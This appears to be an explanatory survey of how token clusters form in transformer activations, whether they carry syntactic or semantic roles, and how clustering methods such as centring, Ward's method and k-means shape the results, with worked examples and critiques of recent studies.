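# Token clusters in transformer activations: their syntactic and semantic roles and how to test them

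## What a token cluster is and what it means for one to have a role

A token cluster is a group of words, or pieces of words, whose vectors lie close together inside a language model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each piece of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and revise it in a series of steps. At many of those steps, the vectors form clusters. Some clusters look like parts of speech, word senses or topics, while others contain only repetitions of a single word. It is still an open question whether these clusters correspond to units of language and whether the model uses them, and versions of that question are older than transformers.

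### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, the units it reads and predicts. A token is often a whole word, but sometimes a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. If the sentence "The bank raised fees after the river flooded the bank." is split into one token per word plus the full stop, it has eleven tokens, and "bank" is the second and the tenth.

For each token the model looks up a starting vector, and most designs mix in some information about position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for the last "bank" can pick up something from "river". The feed-forward network works on each position by itself. Neither part throws the old vector away.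 The code in *Beyond Self-Attention*, a study of a small transformer with six such layers, shows each part adding its output to what is already there:

x ← x + Attention(norm(x))
x ← x + FeedForward(norm(x))

Here "norm" is a rescaling step. The residual stream is the running sum x at one token position, and an activation is the vector it holds for one token occurrence at one layer. Counting the starting vectors, GPT-2 small produces 13 activations for each token, or 143 for the example sentence.

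The two "banks" begin with the same looked-up vector and differ only in position. How different their vectors become depends partly on the model. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so "The" is the only context that can affect the first "bank", however many layers the model has. BERT, a Google model from 2018, uses context from both directions, so "raised fees" can affect the first "bank" and mark it as a lender. A left-to-right model might therefore fail to group this "bank" with other lenders, even if it separates the two senses well when the evidence comes before the word.

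To call two activations close one needs a measure, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24/25, or 0.96. It gives 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), because they differ only in length, and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), because they are at right angles. In hundreds of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a similarity close to 0. A similarity of 0.9 between two activations is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it may only mean that all the vectors in that layer share a large component.

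### Two different things with one name

We can stop the model after layer 8 and look for groups among the eleven activations of the example sentence. "Raised" might be in the same group as "flooded", and one "the" in the same group as another. Such groups are within-text clusters, meaning that every member comes from the same text and the same run of the model.

A corpus cluster is a group of tokens with similar activations, found by searching across many texts at once, such as the layer-8 activations of every token in thousands of texts. The last "bank" may fall in a cluster with occurrences from other texts, such as geography articles. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which searches the activations of language models for concepts, has a labelling prompt that describes such a group as tokens that "trigger a similar internal representation pattern" at a given layer. A 2026 clustering of activations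 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also produced corpus clusters.

People use the word "concept" for both kinds of cluster, which makes them easy to confuse. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) study a simplified mathematical model of attention in which the tokens of one text gather as they pass through the layers. They take this as a sign that representations, including "concepts", are emerging. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) use the word for groups of occurrences from many texts, which they compare with a large set of human-defined categories.

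A finding about one kind of cluster does not carry over to the other. One reason is that the two kinds arise differently. Attention works only within a text. The tokens of the example sentence act on each other at every layer and can draw each other together, but an occurrence of "bank" in a geography article has no effect on the one in the example. If their activations are close, it is because the same weights have turned similar inputs into similar outputs. A theorem about tokens that attract one another therefore does not apply to corpus clusters, and finding corpus clusters does not confirm the theorem.

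Which tokens cluster together also depends on which other tokens are being clustered. "Raised" and "flooded" may pair up in the example because the sentence has no other verbs. In a corpus, "flooded" can cluster with hundreds of its other occurrences, and the pair may separate. Conversely, eleven tokens in a sentence might belong to eleven different corpus clusters, each with an obvious grammatical character, and the sentence alone would then contain no cluster. Similarly, topic can separate texts across a corpus, but it can't explain why only some tokens cluster within a text on a single subject, because all the tokens share that topic.

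### What the members of a cluster can share

A property is lexical if a token's spelling determines it. A cluster containing every occurrence of "bank" is lexical, regardless of what the word means in each one.

A syntactic property is a grammatical one, such as part of speech, grammatical function or membership in the same phrase. Suppose a cluster contains "fees" from "raised fees", "bank" from "flooded the bank" and "windows" from "broke the windows". All three are direct objects, so the cluster's syntactic role is direct object.

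A semantic property concerns meaning, such as topic, word sense or kind of entity. "River", "shore", "delta" and the last "bank" would form a cluster whose semantic role is something like "places where land meets water". Linguists use "semantic role" differently, to mean the part a participant plays in an event. In "the bank raised fees", the bank is the agent, the one who acts, and the fees are the patient, the thing acted upon. A cluster's semantic role concerns agents or patients only if that is what its members have in common.

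The tokens in a real cluster rarely share only one kind of property. "Raised" and "flooded" share the ending "-ed", the past tense and, loosely, the idea of something going up. A researcher who labels a cluster containing them "past-tense verbs" has chosen one of several descriptions that fit equally well. The balance between these kinds of property appears to change with depth in the model. In seven transformer models, Sajjad and colleagues found that lexical groupings such as shared affixes dominated the lower layers, while the middle and higher layers represented morphological and syntactic relations better. Some of their clusters combined several kinds of property and matched none of the human-defined categories adequately.

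*Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) examines a case close to the example sentence, the single token "bank" in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It finds that occurrences of the token group by the sense of the word, by its role in a syntactic constituent (a phrase that behaves as a unit, like "the river"), or by both. It also reports that information not normally called syntactic or semantic, such as traces of frequency, affects where the vectors lie and may be impossible to separate from the rest. This makes it harder to sort clusters neatly into linguistic kinds.

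### Nouns and verbs in a network from 1990

The idea of finding linguistic categories by clustering activations predates the transformer. Elman (1990) trained a simple recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time along with a copy of its own previous internal state. He generated the training text from 29 words and a set of templates, such as a human eating a food or a monster destroying something fragile. He then joined 10,000 sentences of two or three words, without breaks, into a stream of 27,354 words. He encoded each word as a string of 31 bits with a single bit on, so no two codes resembled each other, and nothing in the code for "cookie" marked it as a noun or as edible. The network was trained only to predict the next word. After six passes through the stream, its outputs matched the expected frequencies of the possible next words with a mean cosine of 0.916.

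Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through again and saved the 150-number internal state at every word. He averaged the vectors for each word and arranged the 29 averages in a tree by hierarchical clustering, which puts similar items on neighbouring branches and joins similar branches higher up. Verbs and nouns came out on separate branches. The verbs divided further by whether they always, sometimes or never take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Food and breakable things had their own branches.

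Averaging alone can produce a tree like this, as Tony Plate pointed out to Elman, who reported it in a footnote. The network's internal state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words, so their averages would be similar even if the network had learned nothing. Elman therefore also clustered every occurrence individually. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no occurrence fell in the branch of a different word. This rules out averaging as the explanation, though repeating the analysis on an untrained network with random weights would test more directly what learning contributed. In the second tree, occurrences grouped first by word form, and the words then grouped into nouns and verbs at a higher level. Within the branch for "boy", sentence-initial occurrences grouped together, with some exceptions, and so did sentence-final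 ones. The same pattern held for "girl".

In a further test, Elman generated a new set of sentences in which "man" was replaced with "zog", a code the network had not been trained on. Without further training, "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree, so its position must have come from the words around it. However, this test also used averaged vectors, so Plate's warning applies here too.

Grammar and meaning are also hard to tell apart in such a small world. The network has no access to food except through the text, so "cookie" counts as food only because it appears after "eat". *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* explored various ways of clustering the internal states of such networks and found that a wide variety of measures gave similar results. The groupings appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences. A cluster can accurately summarise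 the training text without showing what the network does with that information.

### The question as it stood in July 2026

In July 2026, a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts a good deal of informal AI research, studied token clusters within single texts in trained transformers. The opening post, *Part 1*, reported such clusters in GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT (a BERT variant that applies the same layer repeatedly), and also in models with random weights. The experiments examined whether clusters form and persist, how attention relates to them, and whether the process follows a mathematical theory of attention. Answering these questions doesn't require any reference to parts of speech or word senses.

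*Part 1* nevertheless describes the groups as "semantically coherent" and calls them "the natural candidate for where the model's computation lives". The first phrase describes what the members have in common and the second describes what the model does with them, but neither follows from the geometry. The series leaves the clusters' syntactic and semantic roles to later posts, and it raises but does not answer the question of whether a model's important computations correspond to clusters at all.

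The word "role" causes some of the confusion because it can mean either a property the tokens share or a function the cluster performs. People often use it to make three claims at once, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim about a cluster's role is that it correlates with a linguistic category, meaning its members belong to the category more often than tokens in general do. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) counts a cluster as aligned when at least 90% of its tokens share a predefined syntactic label. On a similar test for English text, a cluster of fifty occurrences of "the" would score 100% as a cluster of determiners. Because its tokens also share a spelling, the score is no reason to prefer the grammatical description.

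A stronger claim is that the cluster carries the category beyond word form. A token's cluster must then give information about its grammar or meaning that its spelling does not. There is room for this with an ambiguous word like "bank", but almost none with "the". The RoBERTa result in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* is evidence for the stronger claim because every item had the same spelling, but it is not conclusive. The syntactic information in those groups often concerned words very near "bank", even adjacent to it, so some of the grouping may reflect which word was next to it.

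The strongest claim is that later layers use the category. Suppose that after layer 8 the last "bank" of the example sits in a cluster of riverbanks. If layers 9 to 12 use this, moving the token's activation into a cluster of lenders should make words about mud and erosion less likely to come next and words about vaults and customers more likely. If the predictions do not change, a researcher could still read the word sense off the activation, but the model did not use it for that prediction. This is quite possible, because a vector of 768 numbers can hold a lot of information that no later layer uses. A change in the output would not be enough to show that the model uses word sense, because the two clusters may also differ in other ways, and moving the activation changes all the differing features at once.

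## Why tokens cluster: attention, training and prediction

Token clusters have two main explanations. The first is attention, which adds to each token's vector a weighted average of the others and so tends to draw similar tokens together, whatever the text is about. The second is training to predict the next token, which favors similar vectors for contexts with similar continuations. Because attention can produce clusters even in a model that has learned no language, the presence of clusters doesn't by itself show that they have a syntactic or semantic role.

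### Tokens as particles on a sphere

*A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats each token as a particle that moves from layer to layer, with depth as time. Its simplified transformer has attention and layer normalisation but no feed-forward network. Layer normalisation in this model rescales every vector to length 1, so all the particles lie on the surface of a sphere.

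Real attention uses learned matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much weight one token gives another, and the value matrix determines what passes between them. Geshkovski and colleagues set all three to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The weights then depend only on cosine similarity, and what token i receives from token j is just the vector xⱼ. Its equation of motion is

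dxᵢ/dt = P( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ ), where wᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the sum is an average of all the tokens that gives more weight to those similar to xᵢ. P removes the part of that average that points along xᵢ: P(y) = y − (xᵢ·y)xᵢ. The remainder moves the token along the sphere towards its neighbours, and no term in the equation pushes tokens apart.

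The inverse temperature, β, controls how strongly the attention weights favour similar tokens. At β = 0, every token gets the same weight. At β = 9, a token gives another token at right angles to it about 1/8,100 of the weight it gives itself. In a real model, the effective value of β comes from the magnitude of the query and key matrices and a fixed scaling factor, rather than from a separate parameter.

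One number tracks how far the tokens have gathered. For n tokens, the interaction energy is

E = (1 / 2βn²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

The energy is highest when all the tokens coincide and low when they spread evenly over the sphere. It never falls under the equation of motion, but this result depends on the choice of matrices. If the value matrix is minus the identity, tokens repel each other and the energy decreases.

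*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) points out that the same equation describes a version of mean-shift, a standard clustering algorithm that moves each data point towards the densest region nearby and then recomputes the densities. The idealised attention layer is therefore a clustering algorithm, so we should expect its tokens to cluster.

### Two tokens, worked through

Take a text of two tokens and let u be the cosine between them. Each token's product with itself is 1, so each gives the other the weight w = e^(βu) / (e^β + e^(βu)). After the projection, the first token moves with velocity w(x₂ − u x₁). The product of that velocity with x₂ is w(1 − u²), and the second token's motion contributes the same amount again. This gives

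du/dt = 2(1 − u²) e^(βu) / (e^β + e^(βu))

The right-hand side is positive unless u is 1 or −1, so the two tokens always approach each other unless they start out exactly opposite. How fast they approach depends heavily on β:

| Cosine u | Rate of approach at β = 1 | Rate of approach at β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.00025 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

At β = 1, the three rates are within about a factor of three of each other. At β = 9, a pair that is already close approaches some 450 times faster than a pair at right angles. Integrating the equation shows that moving from u = 0 to u = 0.9 takes about 1.9 units of time at β = 1 and about 460 at β = 9. If one layer counts as roughly one unit of time, the pair at β = 9 would barely have moved by the end of a 12-layer model.

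### Fast grouping, slow merging

With many tokens, this difference in speed produces two stages. Tokens that start near each other gather quickly, and the resulting groups then approach one another so slowly that they look fixed. This arrangement is called metastable because it lasts a long time but is not final. In simulations by Geshkovski and colleagues, random tokens on a circle settled temporarily into two groups at β = 4 and three at β = 9.

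In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement provably ends as a single point, for any β. Geshkovski and colleagues had only simulations for the intermediate stage, and they posed metastability as an open problem.

Later work solved part of this problem. Rigollet reviews a proof for tokens that start in several well-separated sets. Each set contracts into a tight group in a time proportional to β, and the groups then last for a time that grows exponentially with β. The energy stays flat while the groups last and jumps when two of them merge, so its plot against time looks like a staircase. Bruno and colleagues proved that when β is very large, the two closest groups merge while the rest stay still.

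The number of groups that form depends on the tokens' starting positions. If the tokens start evenly spread, calculations in one-dimensional settings show the number of groups growing roughly as the square root of β. This number does not depend on how many parts of speech or topics the text contains.

### Crowding and clusters in trained models

Geshkovski and colleagues supported the theory with one trained model and one paragraph. In ALBERT XLarge, the cosines between the tokens of a Wikipedia paragraph concentrated near 1 over successive layers. *Part 1* of the July 2026 LessWrong series covers more models and texts. The models were four sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of ALBERT. The texts were eight passages of about 23 to 512 tokens, including an article on Charlotte Brontë, some of the Iliad in English, some Camus in French, Python code and LaTeX, with a run of repeated full stops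 as a control. The experimenters also ran GPT-2 Large and ALBERT-base with random weights. Because ALBERT repeats a single layer, they could run the base version for up to 48 steps, although it was trained with 12.

The simplest measurement was the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9:

| Model | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained | reaches 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL, trained | 0.01–0.16 |
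| GPT-2 Large, random weights | about 0.75 |
| ALBERT-base, trained, 12 steps | about 0 |
| ALBERT-base, trained, run far past 12 steps | about 1 |
| ALBERT-base, random weights | 1 by about step 3 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, trained, 48 steps | below 0.30 |

Two of the models were also tested with random weights, and in both, the tokens were far more crowded than with trained weights. *Part 1* concludes that the architecture crowds tokens by default and that training counteracts this. The conclusion rests on only two comparisons, though both show a large difference.

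The clusters are too small to explain the crowding in GPT-2 small, where around 90% of token pairs have a cosine above 0.9. HDBSCAN, a method that looks for dense regions and may leave tokens out, put roughly half the tokens into about 50 clusters per text in the trained models. For a text of 450 tokens, that is four or five tokens per cluster. If the clusters were equal in size, pairs within them would make up about 0.4% of all pairs. Nearly all the tokens point in a similar direction, and the clusters are small, denser groups among them.

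The finding that half of the tokens fall in clusters is also weak evidence for learned structure. The search allowed clusters as small as two tokens, and in any scatter of points some pairs will be close by chance. GPT-2 Large with random weights had about the same share of its tokens in clusters as the trained version, though the trained model had more clusters, and they were smaller and less tightly packed. The series raises the possibility that the count of about 50 clusters in model after model reflects something universal. A more mundane explanation is that the models processed the same texts and the experimenters used the same settings.

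A third measurement, effective rank, estimates how many directions the vectors of a text occupy. It is 1 if they all lie along one line and rises as they spread out. The series gives inconsistent values for it. *Part 1* gives about 1.6 for GPT-2 small and 5 to 55 for GPT-2 Large, while elsewhere the series gives around 250 for the trained models. *Part 1* computes the rank from vectors at their original lengths, so a few very long vectors can dominate it, but it also mentions a version with all lengths set to 1, which may be the source of the higher figures. Those figures cannot exceed 450, because 450 tokens cannot occupy more than 450 directions, and this limit may be why models with 768 and 1,600 dimensions had such similar values. The inconsistency does not affect the finding that ALBERT with random weights falls to fewer than two directions almost at once.

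### Energy, persistence and attention

The clearest departure from the theory was in the energy. It fell by more than 0.1% in at least one layer of every trained model, on every text and at every β tested, which cannot happen in the identity-matrix model.

*Part 1* suggests that the value matrix may be the cause, since a learned one can repel tokens or rotate them. The repulsive case above shows that a value matrix alone could make the energy fall. But the vectors in the experiment had also passed through feed-forward networks, which the theory omits, and measuring the energy alone can't separate the two causes. It is also unclear whether falling energy distinguishes trained models from untrained ones. For GPT-2 Large with random weights, *Part 1* reports that the energy falls on most texts, but elsewhere the series describes a steady rise. If *Part 1* is right, a stack of different random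 matrices is enough to make the energy fall.

A metastable state also has to last. In the series, the pattern of similarities hardly changed from one layer to the next, but this would be likely even without clusters, because each layer only adds to a running sum. Following individual clusters is more informative. The experimenters traced about 287 clusters over 48 steps of ALBERT-base on the Wikipedia text and recorded roughly 57 merges. The clusters lasted about 5 steps on average, and the longest lasted about 27.

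*Part 1* uses a loose rule for treating two clusters as the same: the tokens they share must make up at least a tenth of all the tokens in the two clusters combined. Two clusters of five tokens pass if they share just one, since the overlap is 1/9, so a cluster counted as surviving may consist mostly of new tokens. *Part 1* also doesn't quantify the gap between the fast and slow stages, because its detector misclassifies a fully collapsed text as a long-lasting state. Trained models clearly contain clusters, but the evidence that these are metastable states in the theory's sense is much weaker.

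From about layer 7 onward in trained GPT-2 Large, the unclustered tokens received almost 90% of the attention, although they made up only about half of the text. With random weights, the clustered tokens received a slight majority. The trained model's result is surprising because, taken at face value, it conflicts with the suggestion in *Part 1* that the model's computation happens in the clusters.

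The first token alone could be responsible for the whole effect. Left-to-right models often attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. Suppose that in GPT-2 Large this token is outside every cluster and receives 80% of the attention, and that the other 20% is split evenly between clustered and unclustered tokens. Unclustered tokens would then receive 90% of the attention without any general bias toward them. Repeating the count without the first token would show whether it accounts for the effect.

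*Part 1* also examined whether attention stays inside separate groups of tokens. GPT-2's causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones, makes attention look fragmented whatever the weights are. Attention therefore appeared to stay inside separate groups everywhere in GPT-2, and the same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Large with random weights. ALBERT has no causal mask. Some of its attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) keep to separate groups when the model is trained, but none do with random weights, so the grouping in ALBERT is learned.

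The check compared how divided attention was at each layer with how many clusters the layer had. It did not test whether the groups in attention contained the same tokens as the clusters of vectors, so the two may differ.

### Where real models leave the sphere

The theory's sphere is a better approximation for some models than for others. *Part 1* assumes that every model it tests only divides each vector by its length. GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT use the older form of layer normalisation, which first subtracts the average of the vector's entries and afterwards applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. The learned scale turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. Geshkovski and colleagues justify ignoring it by citing ALBERT XLarge, where the scales are nearly identical (a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008). In a model with less even scales, two tokens could be close by cosine and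 still give the attention layer quite different inputs.

The speed of clustering also depends on where the model rescales its vectors. BERT and ALBERT rescale the running sum after each step, as in the theory. GPT-2 rescales only the copy it feeds into each step, so the running sum keeps its own length, and as that length grows, each new contribution turns the vector less. Rigollet calculates the effect for tokens that all start at equal angles to each other. The gap between their cosine and 1 shrinks like e^(−2t) when rescaling comes after each step, but only like 1/t² when it comes before. Ignoring constants, the gap at t = 12 is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ in the first case and 0.007 in the second.

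In the July data for models with random weights, ALBERT-base collapsed by step 3, while GPT-2 Large levelled off with about three quarters of its pairs above 0.9. The series' explanation is that GPT-2 has new matrices at every layer, so the point of attraction keeps moving. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in where they rescale and in whether they have a causal mask, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three differences.

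Another of the series' conclusions rests on a misreading. *Part 1* cites the theorem about convergence to a single point, which assumes identity matrices and gives no speed. It reads the theorem as saying that higher dimension means faster convergence, and presents its ALBERT results as falsifying that claim. ALBERT-base, with 768 dimensions, collapsed within about 24 steps, while ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048, had not collapsed after 48. This observation may still be useful. *Part 1* finds that models collapse more slowly when the value matrix stretches vectors less, which is a reasonable hypothesis but is based on only a handful of models.

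The measurements also used texts of at most 512 tokens, so they are a poor guide to texts of many thousands. If a text grows and the scale of attention stays fixed, the attention weights become more equal and each layer comes closer to averaging all the tokens, which Rigollet shows speeds up the collapse. Some long-context models, including Qwen, counter this by raising the scale with the logarithm of the text's length.

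### How training and causal attention change the theory

Most mathematical analyses of token clustering take the weights as given. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) study what happens when the feed-forward weights are trained and attention stays fixed. They replace the individual tokens with a continuous distribution and add a little random noise to the tokens' motion. Training minimises a loss at the last layer plus a penalty on large weights.

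Working against attention requires larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Doing so early is wasteful because attention will pull the tokens back together before the end. The most efficient course is to let the tokens cluster in the first layers, leave them there through the middle, and use larger weights near the output, where the feed-forward part can move the tokens in whatever direction lowers the loss. Isobe and colleagues prove that a single training step is enough to make the tokens leave the clustered state late in the network. They also prove that, with the best possible weights, the tokens stay near that state through the middle layers.

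In the July data, GPT-2 Large's tokens moved apart through most of the network and drew together again only near the end, nearly the reverse of this order. The theorem and GPT-2 might differ for many reasons. One is that real training also changes the attention matrices. Another is that the theorem requires an attention matrix with one dominant direction, so its clustered state is a single clump around that direction or its opposite, rather than 50 small clusters. The result shows that training can counter attraction and gives one mechanism, but the mechanism in GPT-2 is probably different.

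Causal attention changes the theory in a different way. Rigollet's analysis leaves out the causal mask, with a remark that masked attention shows closely related behaviour. The two-token case makes the main difference visible. The first token can attend only to itself, the projection cancels that contribution, and so it never moves. The second token travels towards it at half the earlier rate:

du/dt = (1 − u²) e^(βu) / (e^β + e^(βu))

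In a longer text, only earlier tokens influence a given token. The first token acts as an anchor for all the others, and late tokens have almost no influence.

With identity matrices, the more attention a token receives, the more strongly it attracts the others. If the first token explains the 90% figure, this link doesn't hold in trained GPT-2 Large, because that token would draw most of the attention and still sit outside every cluster. Learned value matrices allow this, since a token can receive a large attention weight and pass on a vector that moves the others very little.

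### Prediction as an alternative source of clusters

The rival account starts with how GPT-2 predicts the next token. The model scores each token w in its vocabulary by taking the dot product h·v_w, where h is the model's final vector and v_w is a vector belonging to w. The probability of w is proportional to e^(h·v_w).

Suppose two contexts, with final vectors h and h′, lead to the same probabilities. Their scores can then differ only by the same constant for every token, so h − h′ is at right angles to every difference v_w − v_z between two vocabulary vectors. GPT-2 has about 50,000 vocabulary vectors, and their differences almost certainly span all 768 dimensions. Only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so h = h′. Training towards good predictions therefore pushes contexts with identical continuations to the same point.

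The argument is weaker when predictions are similar but not identical. Raising an unlikely word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million barely changes the prediction, but it requires a different final vector. Similar predictions therefore make it likely, but not certain, that the final vectors are close.

The argument is also weaker for layers further from the output. A middle-layer activation contributes to predicting the next token, but attention can also pass it to later positions, so it may carry information, such as the topic of the paragraph, that doesn't affect the next word. BERT and ALBERT learn to predict masked words, so the same reasoning links their last-layer activations to the word at the same position, not the next one.

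Elman's recurrent network had no attention layer, yet its states grouped into nouns and verbs, so prediction can produce such groups without attraction. Tokens also clustered in the models with random weights, which had never learned to predict anything. Each explanation therefore accounts for some clusters that the other cannot. Attraction explains little about corpus clusters, so the grammatical groupings that Sajjad and colleagues found in higher layers need another explanation, and prediction is the obvious candidate.

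### What each account implies about linguistic content

Under pure attraction, tokens cluster according to their initial similarity. In "The bank raised fees after the river flooded the bank", the two occurrences of "bank" start out almost alike, so they should be among the first to merge, along with the two occurrences of "the", forming lexical clusters.

The equation also treats a text as an unordered collection, so word order enters only through the position information in the starting vectors. Neighbouring words could cluster because their positions are similar, and the cluster might look like a phrase. Nothing in the process could separate "bank" meaning a lender from "bank" meaning the side of a river. With learned query and key matrices, tokens of different forms can attract each other, perhaps in grammatically sensible ways. The linguistic content then comes from what the matrices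 have learned, and attraction only makes it easier to see.

If prediction causes the clustering, the last layer of GPT-2 should group the same tokens by what may follow them. An object is likely to follow both "raised" and "flooded". The first "bank" and "river" are both subjects, so a verb is likely to come next. The sentence can end after the last "bank", as it could have after "fees". These clusters would often match grammatical function, though not perfectly, because a noun, an adjective and an adverb can all come before a comma. Meaning would affect the clusters to the extent that it changes the likely continuations, as it does when "river" and "bank" take different verbs.

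The two accounts therefore differ on the two occurrences of "bank". On the attraction account, they should move closer together as depth increases, while on the prediction account they should be well apart by the last layer of GPT-2, because one is a subject and the other an object. The prediction account would separate them even in a sentence where both had the same meaning.

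## How clusters are found and what each method assumes

Whether two occurrences of "bank" share a cluster can depend on the clustering algorithm and on how the activations were prepared beforehand. These choices can make lexical clusters almost inevitable or impossible.

### Which tokens go in

*Beyond Linear Concepts* samples 5,000 sentences from Wikipedia, cuts each to 128 tokens and keeps 100,000 token positions at random. About one in twenty words of ordinary English is "the", so a sample like this contains thousands of copies, enough to fill many clusters with nothing else. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, instead drop tokens that occur fewer than five times and keep at most 20 random occurrences of nearly every other token. Under that cap, a cluster of fifty must contain at least three different tokens, so large single-word clusters disappear even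 though the model is unchanged.

Dropping common words altogether can reduce the share of part-of-speech tags that clusters match. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, clustered activations from layer 20 of Meta's Llama-2-7B with and without the words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. The filter halved the data, and the share of tags that matched at least one cluster fell from 56% to 29%. Some of that drop was probably unavoidable, because a tag such as "determiner" covers a handful of very common words, and no cluster can match a tag whose words have been removed.

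The number of documents matters as well as the number of tokens, because tokens from one document share a topic, a style and a set of names. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) clusters 3.9 million tokens from 3,000 documents, about 1,300 tokens per document, so the effective sample size for a claim about topics is closer to 3,000 than to 3.9 million.

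Methods also differ in how they treat words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. Suppose "flooded" becomes "flood" and "ed". In a left-to-right model, the activation of "flood" cannot depend on "ed", so it carries no information about the past tense unless earlier words indicate it. Only the last piece's activation can reflect the whole word. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) averages the activations of a word's pieces, which mixes the last piece's activation with those of earlier pieces. *Beyond Linear Concepts* keeps the pieces separate, and its labelling prompt specifies names such as "verb suffix -ing" for clusters of word endings.

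### When a few dimensions decide the distance

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖), and one large term can outweigh the rest. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although their second entries have opposite signs. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each dimension contributes to the average similarity between tokens in four transformers, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for about 97% of the average similarity. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99%. Removing GPT-2's three dimensions changed which tokens looked alike, and the new similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones.

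The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between two first-position tokens was above 0.99, whatever the tokens were, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Yet setting the dominant dimensions to zero in GPT-2's last layer barely changed its predictions. Clusters based on raw cosine similarity can therefore reflect position and punctuation more than information that matters for predicting the next word.

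Subtracting the mean, or centring, removes a constant offset but does not correct for a large spread in one dimension. For example, four tokens at (20, 1), (20, −1), (−20, 1) and (−20, −1) already have a mean of zero, but the first entry still dominates every cosine. The first token has a cosine of 0.995 with the second and −0.995 with the third. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, here 20 and 1. Both cosines then become 0, because each pair has equal values in one entry and opposite values in the other.

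Real models behave similarly. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarities with human ratings of how alike two words are. Centring improved the match in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary most. Standardising improved it everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Removing the seven directions of greatest variance failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing values with ranks helped everywhere, but often less.

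Those ratings concern the general meaning of a word, and the vectors were averages over hundreds of sentences, so the result doesn't show which correction is best for grammar or word sense. Standardising also gives a dimension that hardly varies the same weight as any other, and the small variations it magnifies may be noise. It is sensible to run the clustering with and without standardising and see which clusters appear both times.

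Many pipelines also scale every activation to length 1. This prevents a few very long vectors from dominating, but it does nothing about a dominant dimension, since all the entries of a vector shrink by the same factor. It does settle the choice between the two usual distances. For vectors of length 1,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

so straight-line (Euclidean) distance and cosine similarity rank all pairs in the same order. Centring has to come before the scaling, because subtracting a mean afterwards changes the lengths again.

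### Ward's method and k-means

Six tokens on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30, are enough to show how the main algorithms differ. Most people would see a group of three, a pair and an isolated token.

Ward's method starts with every token in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until one is left. It always picks the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between the tokens and their centroids. For clusters A and B, with centroids a and b, the addition is

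|A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖a − b‖²

Joining 0 and 1 increases the total squared distance of points from their cluster means by 0.5, as does joining 10 and 11. Adding 2 to the first pair increases it by 1.5. The next smallest increase is 108.3, from merging {0, 1, 2} with {10, 11}, and adding 30 then increases it by 529.2. The jump from 1.5 to 108.3 is a good reason to stop at three clusters, but the method keeps merging until one cluster remains, so the analyst has to decide where to cut the tree. Activations rarely show such a clear jump. Hawasly and colleagues chose 600 clusters because earlier work on BERT had found 600 to 1,000 satisfactory, while two standard rules for choosing the number had given inconsistent results.

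K-means is designed to minimise the same total, but for a number of clusters chosen at the start. It places k centroids, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of its tokens, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. With k = 2 and starting centroids at 0 and 30, it ends with {0, 1, 2, 10, 11} and {30}, for a total of 110.8. With starting centroids at 0 and 10, it ends with {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 30}, for a total of 256. It stops there because every token is already assigned to the nearer of the two centroids, 1 and 17. K-means therefore needs several random starts (Hawasly and colleagues used ten).

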